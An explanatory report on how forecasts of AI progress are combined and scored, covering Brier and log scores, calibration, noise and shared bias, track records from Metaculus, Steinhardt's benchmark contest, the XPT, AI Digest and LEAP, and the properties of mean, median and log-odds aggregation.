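# Combining and rewarding expert forecasts of AI progress: what makes them more accurate

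## What does it mean to combine forecasts, and how is accuracy measured?

Forecast aggregation means combining several people's forecasts on one question into a single forecast. Suppose five people estimate the chance that an AI system will pass a certain test by a certain date, and they answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Most public forecasts of AI combine answers like these. A survey team, forecasting website or market reports one probability or one year, and readers rarely see how much the individual answers differed. The published number depends on the aggregation rule (the formula that combines the answers), on who answered, and on what they stood to gain by answering accurately.

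The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted, here 20%. The mean is their sum divided by their number, here 31%. Other rules first convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A forecast of 80% has odds of 4, and a forecast of 20% has odds of 0.25. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and for the five forecasts they are −2.94, −2.20, −1.39, −0.41 and 1.39. A forecast of 50% has log odds of zero, and 20% and 80% are equally far from it on either side. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, and the same change in probability changes them more near 0% or 100%. Going from 5% to 10% adds 0.75, while going from 40% to 45% adds only 0.20. Averaging the five log odds and converting the result back to a probability gives a combined forecast of about 25%.

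### Scoring a forecast

To choose between 20%, 25% and 31% on evidence, we need outcomes and a measure of accuracy. The usual measure, the Brier score, comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the AI system passes its test, the forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it fails, the forecast scores 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

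Published Brier scores use more than one scale, so readers need to check the scale before comparing two figures. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. On a yes/no question, this counts the same gap twice, and the worst score is 2. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, still uses this formula. In GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a forecast of 70% on an event that happens scores 0.18. The one-sided version, which counts the gap for only one of the two answers, gives 0.09.

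The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 80% forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the system passes and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it fails. Here higher is better, zero is perfect, and there is no lower limit.

| Forecast | Brier score if the system passes | Brier score if it fails | Log score if it passes | Log score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
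| 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | −3.00 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The two rules differ near certainty. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. Under the log score, the bolder forecast scores 0.009 better than the 99% forecast if it is right and 2.3 worse if it is wrong. Under the Brier score, the same mistake adds 0.018 to the penalty. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that under the Brier score the expected penalty for a small error is the same whatever the true probability p, while under the log score it is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). The log score therefore penalises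 a small error at 2% about thirteen times as heavily as the same error at 50%. This means the choice of score matters a good deal for questions about rare AI disasters and rather little for questions near even odds.

With three or more possible answers, the Brier and log scores can also rank forecasters differently. MacKay imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50%, 30% and 20% to win, draw and loss, and another gave 55%, 45% and 0%. The first gets the better Brier score, because that score also depends on how forecasters spread probability over the results that did not occur. The second gets the better log score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual result.

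To score well, forecasters need to be calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. To check calibration, Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained half the time when the forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, and 29% of the time when they gave a chance of 40% to 59%. The forecasters were overstating the chance of rain, and Brier concluded that they should adjust their scale.

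Calibration is not enough, though. In a smaller sample of Brier's it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help at all in deciding when to carry an umbrella. On the one-sided scale that person scores 0.21, against about 0.095 for the forecasts that the Weather Bureau actually made. MacKay sets out the arithmetic behind this for forecasts sorted into bands:

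average Brier score = f(1 − f) − resolution + calibration error

Here f is the overall frequency of the event. Resolution measures how far the event's frequency in each band differs from f, so it is higher when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the probability stated for a band and the frequency observed in it.

### Why one outcome says little

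If the AI system passes the test, the person who said 80% will have by far the best score of the five, but this is very weak evidence of skill. Consider a series of questions on which the right probability is always 20%. Anna says 20% each time and Ben says 40%. Ben still beats Anna on every question that resolves yes, which is about one in five. After 16 questions, he has about a one in five chance of being ahead on average Brier score. It takes 64 questions for that chance to fall to around 2%.

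Real question sets on AI are often no larger than this. Metaculus's early analysis of its own AI questions included 64 yes/no questions with known answers, on which its combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. When the analysts simulated a world in which that forecast was perfectly calibrated, it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that the questions resolved independently, but one strong model release can settle several AI questions at once, so 64 related questions provide less evidence than 64 independent ones. Metaculus partly accounts for this in its tournaments, where it typically changes the weight of questions that correlate highly with others in the set.

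Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. If the right probability is p, even a forecaster who knows it expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Someone who knows only how often it rains locally would expect a score of 0.25 in a place where it rains on half of all days, and 0.09 where it rains one day in ten. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different questions. Comparisons between forecasters, or between aggregation rules, are most useful when everyone has answered the same questions over the same period.

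### Noise, shared bias and missing information

Combining forecasts helps because some errors differ from person to person and cancel out. It helps more when these errors make up a larger share of the total error.

Let t be the probability that a careful person would give on the evidence available to the group. Each member reports t + b + e. The term b is a shared bias, the same for everybody, and e is noise, which differs between people, averages zero and has variance σ². If the noise of one person is independent of everyone else's, the mean of n forecasts has an expected squared error around t of

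b² + σ²/n

Averaging divides the variance of the noise by n and leaves the shared bias whole. The Brier score adds one more piece, the uncertainty t(1 − t) that remains even for someone who reports exactly t:

expected Brier score = t(1 − t) + b² + σ²/n

If t = 30%, the shared bias is 10 percentage points and the noise has a standard deviation of 20 points, one person's forecast has an expected score of 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.26. Averaging five people's forecasts lowers this to 0.228, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 0.2204. The expected score stays above 0.22 no matter how many forecasts are averaged. Most of the improvement comes from the first few forecasters, and surveying a thousand people who share a mistaken premise will not remove the error it causes.

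Errors can also be partly shared. If the noise of any two people has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρσ², however large the crowd. In the example above, where σ² is 0.04, a correlation of 0.3 makes that minimum 0.012.

The remaining term, t(1 − t), shrinks only when somebody learns something. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a fair coin tossed twice, where people forecast the chance of two heads. With no information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who hears the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. This variation is neither bias nor noise, because it is correlated with the outcome, and the expected Brier score falls from 0.1875 to 0.125. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% and is biased.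 One who reacts to the toss of an unrelated coin is noisy.

The same team fitted a statistical version of this split to the Good Judgment Project, a four-year series of geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. For forecasts made thirty days before the answer was known, they estimated that removing all noise would cut ordinary participants' Brier score by roughly half. Removing bias would cut it by about a quarter, and perfect information would remove the rest. They concede that their noise term may contain systematic effects that the model misses. They also use *noise* more broadly than the formula above does, to mean any variation unrelated to the outcome. This includes the effect of a false rumour that misleads everyone on one question and never recurs. Such rumours look random over hundreds of questions, but averaging forecasts on the affected question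 doesn't remove the error, because everyone shares it.

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses this split to compare language models trained on different scores. The model trained on the Brier score improved mostly through better information, while a comparatively large part of the improvement in the model trained on the log score came from lower noise.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) measured how much averaging improves real forecasts, using the same tournaments. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people improved their expected Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information, for a net gain of 0.05. Larger crowds added only a little more. Averaging loses information because it treats all disagreement as error, when one person may disagree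 because she knows something that the others do not.

These proportions come from geopolitics and may not carry over to AI. People who forecast AI tend to read the same company announcements and extend the same few trend lines, so a larger part of their error may be shared.

### Who forecasts AI, and what they forecast

Most of the numbers in this report come from surveys of AI researchers, from superforecasters, and from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods. AI researchers know the field but may never have had a forecast scored. Superforecasters are people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments; the Good Judgment Project gave the title to its top 2% each year. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 and since 2025 has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI forecasts.

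Open platforms, which take forecasts from anyone, combine them in different ways. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median. GJ Open's graph shows the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, and until August 2022 it showed their median. If the five people in the opening example had made up that 40%, the graph would have shown 20% before the change and 31% after it. Prediction markets combine forecasts through trading rather than a formula. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, and observers read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%.

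How much evidence of accuracy these groups can offer depends heavily on the kind of question. A question like "What will the best score on this benchmark be at the end of next year?" has a clear answer within months, so organisers can ask many such questions and build up a track record.

Forecasts of when a milestone will be reached are harder to score. Metaculus has asked when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system, which may still be many years away. Forecasters answer with a probability distribution over dates. The platform's analysts scored distributions of this kind by averaging the Brier scores of all the yes/no questions they contain, such as whether the event will happen by 2030 or by 2031. Questions with deadlines can also bias the results, because a question about whether something will happen before 2030 can close early with a yes but can close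 with a no only at the deadline. Counting only the closed questions before then includes too many yeses and makes forecasters who expect fast progress look better than they are.

Some outcomes can't be checked for decades, such as whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, an example Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) use in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Policymakers care most about questions like this, but forecasts on them can't be scored in time to guide policy. The natural substitute is to judge forecasters by their record on short-term questions, though Metaculus cautions that a good record across its AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. Karger and colleagues propose tracking early indicators that have a plausible link to the distant outcome, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how quickly such links weaken over time.

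## How accurate have group forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2018, forecasting platforms and researchers have asked groups of forecasters several hundred questions about AI progress, many of which now have answers. A large share are about benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI models. Groups have usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did. On other subjects, such as computing power, revenue and public opinion, their forecasts have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

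### The first benchmark contests

The crowd did fairly well in an early tournament, which Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks the state of AI, ran from December 2018 to December 2019. It had 100 questions of interest to policymakers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the crowd's average Brier score on the questions with known answers was 0.146, better than the 0.25 that someone would get by always saying 50%. Many of the questions were still open.

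Forecasts were much less accurate in a contest that began in August 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group asked forecasters to predict the best AI score on four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test image and video recognition. Steinhardt recruited the forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that typically pays them under a proper scoring rule, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

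*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored 68%. Both results lay in the far tail of the combined forecast, so the forecasters had also been much too confident. Progress in video recognition was somewhat faster than they expected. They overestimated progress only on a version of the image test with pictures altered to fool the AI system.

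The MATH result was partly bad luck, because researchers published the 50.3% score on the day of the deadline. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution some forecasters could enter. But neither problem affected a separate forecast that Steinhardt bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% in 2026, and AI systems reached that score four years earlier. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too high.

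Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd had given similar forecasts on the same day and did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. These comparisons rest on only two outcomes, and Steinhardt scored his own forecasts. One participant commented that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known the GPT-4 result for months. Forecasters outside the AI companies had no access to such information, so combining more of their forecasts could not have supplied it.

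### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gives a broader test, because it put the same questions to experts and superforecasters. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half from each group. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes its four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in a team drawn from their own group and revised their answers. The organisers next merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated the questions and revised again. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

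The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those years. On some questions, they also rewarded people for predicting what their peers would forecast. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered between $2,000 and $10,000 per person, depending on engagement and accuracy. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

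By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons and climate technology as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities below, which are the chances each group had given to the AI results that occurred. QuALITY tests how well a model understands long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students.

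| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But they were not independent, because the same improvement in language models produced the three benchmark scores and probably the olympiad result too. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. They are still much better evidence for the experts than for the superforecasters. On the log score, the experts would score about 1.04 higher per question, which is equivalent to giving nearly three times as much probability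 to what happened.

Part of the superforecasters' error came from missing a recent result. Steinhardt notes that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would exceed 55%. Around the time those forecasts were due, the language model Minerva raised the record from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

Low estimates of spending growth may also have contributed. The superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and the experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated 34% to 91%. People who expect spending to grow slowly probably also expect slow gains in test scores.

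### Forecasts made since 2025

More recent benchmark forecasts have come closer. AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to predict AI progress during 2025, and 421 people took part. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median forecasts and the results appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

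| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
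| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the reported result was 66.3%, but the result was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast nearly 13 points too low. The RE-Bench result may also be too low, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run some of the strongest models of the time on the benchmark.

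Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high more because of flaws in the benchmark than because of the models' limitations. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that only 5% to 10% of the questions had errors. However, an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it checked, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. A model that solved all the others, and had not seen the faulty ones in training, would score about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88%.

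Participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the risk from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge skill.

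AI Digest has also opened a survey for 2026, but it cannot score all the answers until the year ends.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a more senior panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. For most quantities, each participant gives a median and a range, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports the median of those medians. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Most of LEAP's questions concern 2030 or later, but a few of its forecasts already look too low.

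In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, as the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The forecasts were for the best score to date, so the 2026 result can't be below 33%.

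The test set was too small to establish that this was five years of expected progress in a few weeks. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that it had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. If the 15 problems are a random sample of hard programming tasks, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Counting the best score also biases the result upward, because a lucky run can raise the record but an unlucky run can't lower it. The forecast was probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much.

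Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon show a similar pattern. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record stood at 1.5 hours when LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In less than three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

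In 2025, the panel's median expert also expected AI systems to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90% on the first three tiers of difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The tiers contain different problems, so this score doesn't settle the panel's question. Still, a model that can solve nearly all of the hardest tier would probably score above 75% on the easier ones.

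LEAP's panellists disagree a good deal, which the medians don't show. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's figure. Across the questions that let people express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues estimate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Some panellists may therefore prove accurate on questions where the median is badly wrong.

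### Groups against individuals and simple rules

The XPT provides the most direct evidence that combining forecasts helped. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, that is a move from the 50th percentile to about the 84th. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

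However, the median forecast was no more accurate than extending the existing trend, and there was only weak evidence that it was better than a forecast of no change. Individual participants did worse than both rules. According to the institute, this is because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. But a forecast of no change would have done badly on MATH. The finding therefore applies to the whole mix of questions and is little evidence of whether extending trends is more accurate than people's forecasts on AI benchmarks.

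Metaculus compared its AI forecasts with an easier baseline, a person who knows nothing about the subject. Its community forecast beat that baseline on yes/no questions, with a Brier score of 0.207. On 88 questions about quantities or dates, the community forecast scored 0.096 on the distribution score described earlier, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. Metaculus also publishes a second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and makes the combined answer more confident. It did better than the community forecast on the yes/no questions, at 0.182, and slightly worse on the others, at 0.103. Metaculus was assessing its own record, partly in reply to a claim that it did little better than chance on AI.

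An outside analysis, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), reports less favourable results. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with prize money for accuracy. Prieto analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023, using a version of the log score on which higher is better and zero is no better than spreading probability evenly. The Metaculus forecast averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all comparable questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have worked on them less carefully. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

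Larger crowds also did no better in Prieto's data, where each question had 25 to 100 forecasters. The earlier formula for noise and shared bias would predict this, because combining 25 independent forecasts already cancels most of the noise.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Prieto found no overall tendency to guess too high or too low across the 69 questions, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that difference could be chance. When they guessed too high, they tended to miss by a wide margin, with the true value falling below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th.

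Prieto suggests that AI may have been improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lagged, but he also gives reasons to doubt this. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Paper counts over six months depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or shortly after ChatGPT appeared, so the economic results come from a period when AI companies earned far less than they do now.

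By contrast, participants in the 2025 survey predicted only about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI went on to earn, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. But they overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did. So far, then, forecasts on economic and social questions have not been consistently too high or too low.

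Errors in benchmark forecasts have a clearer direction, although this was not always so. A July 2021 analysis of Metaculus's AI questions found weak evidence that its forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Since then, the large errors on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and cybersecurity have nearly all been underestimates. The exceptions are SWE-bench Verified, where flaws in the test may explain the error, and, in Steinhardt's contest, the altered-image benchmark, which measures how hard a system is to fool.

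General caution about technology does not explain the low benchmark forecasts well, because the XPT's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

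Some shared errors come from the surveys themselves. AI Digest's questionnaire gave $4.7 billion as the starting point for AI company revenue, but the OpenAI part of that figure was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so the old baseline explains some but not most of the shortfall.

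LEAP had a similar problem. Its organisers told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours. That figure came from an early version of a study, and the later version implies about 4.1%. The median expert's forecast for 2030 was 18%, and it might have been higher with the newer figure. Averaging forecasts does not remove this kind of error, because all the panellists saw the same figure.

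### Short-term accuracy and long-term risk

The XPT's organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. They divided participants into quarters by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about existential risk as the less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

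Skill at short-term forecasting may have little to do with views about the end of the century. Alternatively, the questions may measure skill too roughly to reveal a connection, because there were only 38 and many were about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely. The institute concludes only that short-term accuracy provides limited evidence so far.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, have even less of a track record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) review them in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under the researchers' direction. They find that estimated dates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power, but warn that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration.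 This shift is consistent with the surprises on benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the new dates are right. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert still put AGI as late as 2050.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

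## How do the mean, the median and the average of log odds differ?

Most of the group forecasts described above are medians. Combining the same answers in other ways would have given different numbers. The difference is small on most questions but more than tenfold on some questions about rare disasters.

For forecasts p₁ to pₙ, the three basic rules are:

- Mean: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n
- Median: the middle forecast, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even
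- Average of log odds: L = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))]/n, converted back to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Forecasters also call the third rule the geometric mean of odds, because it is the same as multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root. The five forecasts of the AI system passing its test have odds of 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 4. The product of these odds is 0.0039, and its fifth root is 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of about 25%.

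The rules respond very differently when one of the five people changes their answer.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 31% | 20% | 25% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.001%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| 0%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 80% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 99.9% | 35% | 20% | 50% |

### Outliers and very small probabilities

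Cutting the lowest of five forecasts from 5% to 0.1% lowers the mean by about one percentage point, and cutting it further makes almost no difference. The mean also can't fall below the highest forecast divided by the number of forecasts, so one forecast of 80% keeps it at 16% or more even if the other four are zero.

The average of log odds depends on ratios. With five forecasts, each tenfold cut in one small forecast multiplies the combined odds by about 0.63, the fifth root of one tenth. A forecast of exactly 0% has log odds of minus infinity, which makes the combined forecast zero whatever the other forecasts are. The median depends only on the middle answer, so none of the changes in the table affects it.

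On questions about small probabilities, the highest answers largely determine the mean, and very low answers strongly affect the average of log odds. In the XPT, 163 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, answered exactly zero. With the zeros left out and the rest converted to a yearly risk, the mean is 0.120%, the median is 0.013% and the average of log odds is 0.0055%. The mean is about 22 times the average of log odds, but the individual forecasts differed far more. The forecast at the 95th percentile was nearly half a million times the one at the 5th.

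Whether a rule should respond to a very low answer depends on why somebody gave it. Suppose one person says 10% and another, who has inside information, says 0.1%. The mean is about 5%, and it would still be about 5% if the insider had said 0.01%. The average of log odds would fall from 1.0% to 0.3%, so it reflects information that the mean loses. But it would fall just as much if the lower answer were a typing error.

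Careless answers near 50% distort the average of log odds less than they distort the mean. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system that makes five separate attempts at each question and enters 50% for any attempt that fails. If four attempts give 95% and one fails, the mean drops to 86%, while the average of log odds drops only to 91% because 50% has log odds of zero.

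### What the mean guarantees

Under the Brier score, the mean never does worse than the average member of the group. Let m be the mean and o the outcome, 1 or 0. For each person,

pᵢ − o = (pᵢ − m) + (m − o)

Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone leaves

average individual Brier score = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)²

The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. The first term on the right is the Brier score of the mean, and the second is the variance of the forecasts, which is never negative. The mean's Brier score is therefore lower than the members' average Brier score by exactly the variance, so a group that disagrees more gains more from averaging.

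| | Brier score if the system passes | Brier score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five people's own scores | 0.5505 | 0.1705 |
| Mean (31%) | 0.4761 | 0.0961 |
| Median (20%) | 0.6400 | 0.0400 |
| Average of log odds (25%) | 0.5655 | 0.0615 |

The mean improves on the average member by 0.0744, the variance of the five forecasts, whether the system passes or fails. If the system passes, the median and the average of log odds both score worse than the average member. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that the proof for its own system works for averaged probabilities but not for averaged log odds. The guarantee covers only the comparison with the average member. The person who said 80% still beats the mean if the system passes, and another rule may do better than the mean over many questions.

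The average of log odds has a matching guarantee under the log score. Let G be the geometric mean of the five probabilities that the system passes (the fifth root of their product), and H the geometric mean of the five probabilities that it fails. The combined forecast is G/(G + H), so its log score if the system passes is ln G − ln(G + H). Here ln G is the average of the five people's log scores. G + H is at most 1, because a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean and the two ordinary means add up to 1. The combined forecast's score therefore exceeds the five people's average score by −ln(G + H), which is never negative, and the gain is the same if the system fails.

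In the example, G is 0.200 and H is 0.607, so the average of log odds gains 0.215 whether the system passes or fails. The mean also never does worse than the average member on the log score, but it gains 0.44 if the system passes and only 0.13 if it fails. Moving the forecast away from 25%, the average of log odds, would raise the gain for one outcome and lower it for the other. The average of log odds therefore gives the largest guaranteed gain under the log score, and the mean does so under the Brier score.

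Both guarantees compare the combined forecast with the average member. Neither compares one rule for combining forecasts with another, so they don't imply that organisers should use the mean whenever they score with Brier.

### What the median guarantees

The median protects a group against careless members. In a group of 101 people, 50 could enter nonsense and the median would still lie within the range of the other 51 answers, whereas one nonsense answer is enough to ruin an average of log odds.

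The median is also always at least as close to the outcome as half of the group, because the forecasts on the far side of the median are further away. The mean can be further from the outcome than most of the group. If the system in the example fails its test, the mean of 31% is worse than three of the five individual forecasts. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) found that the mean beat most participants in only 67% of the economic forecasting contests it examined. The median beat every participant in 2.6% of the contests, and the mean did so in 1.5%. Participants predicted numbers, such as next month's inflation. On a yes/no question, the outcome lies at one end of the scale, so a combined forecast can beat everybody only if it is more extreme than every individual forecast.

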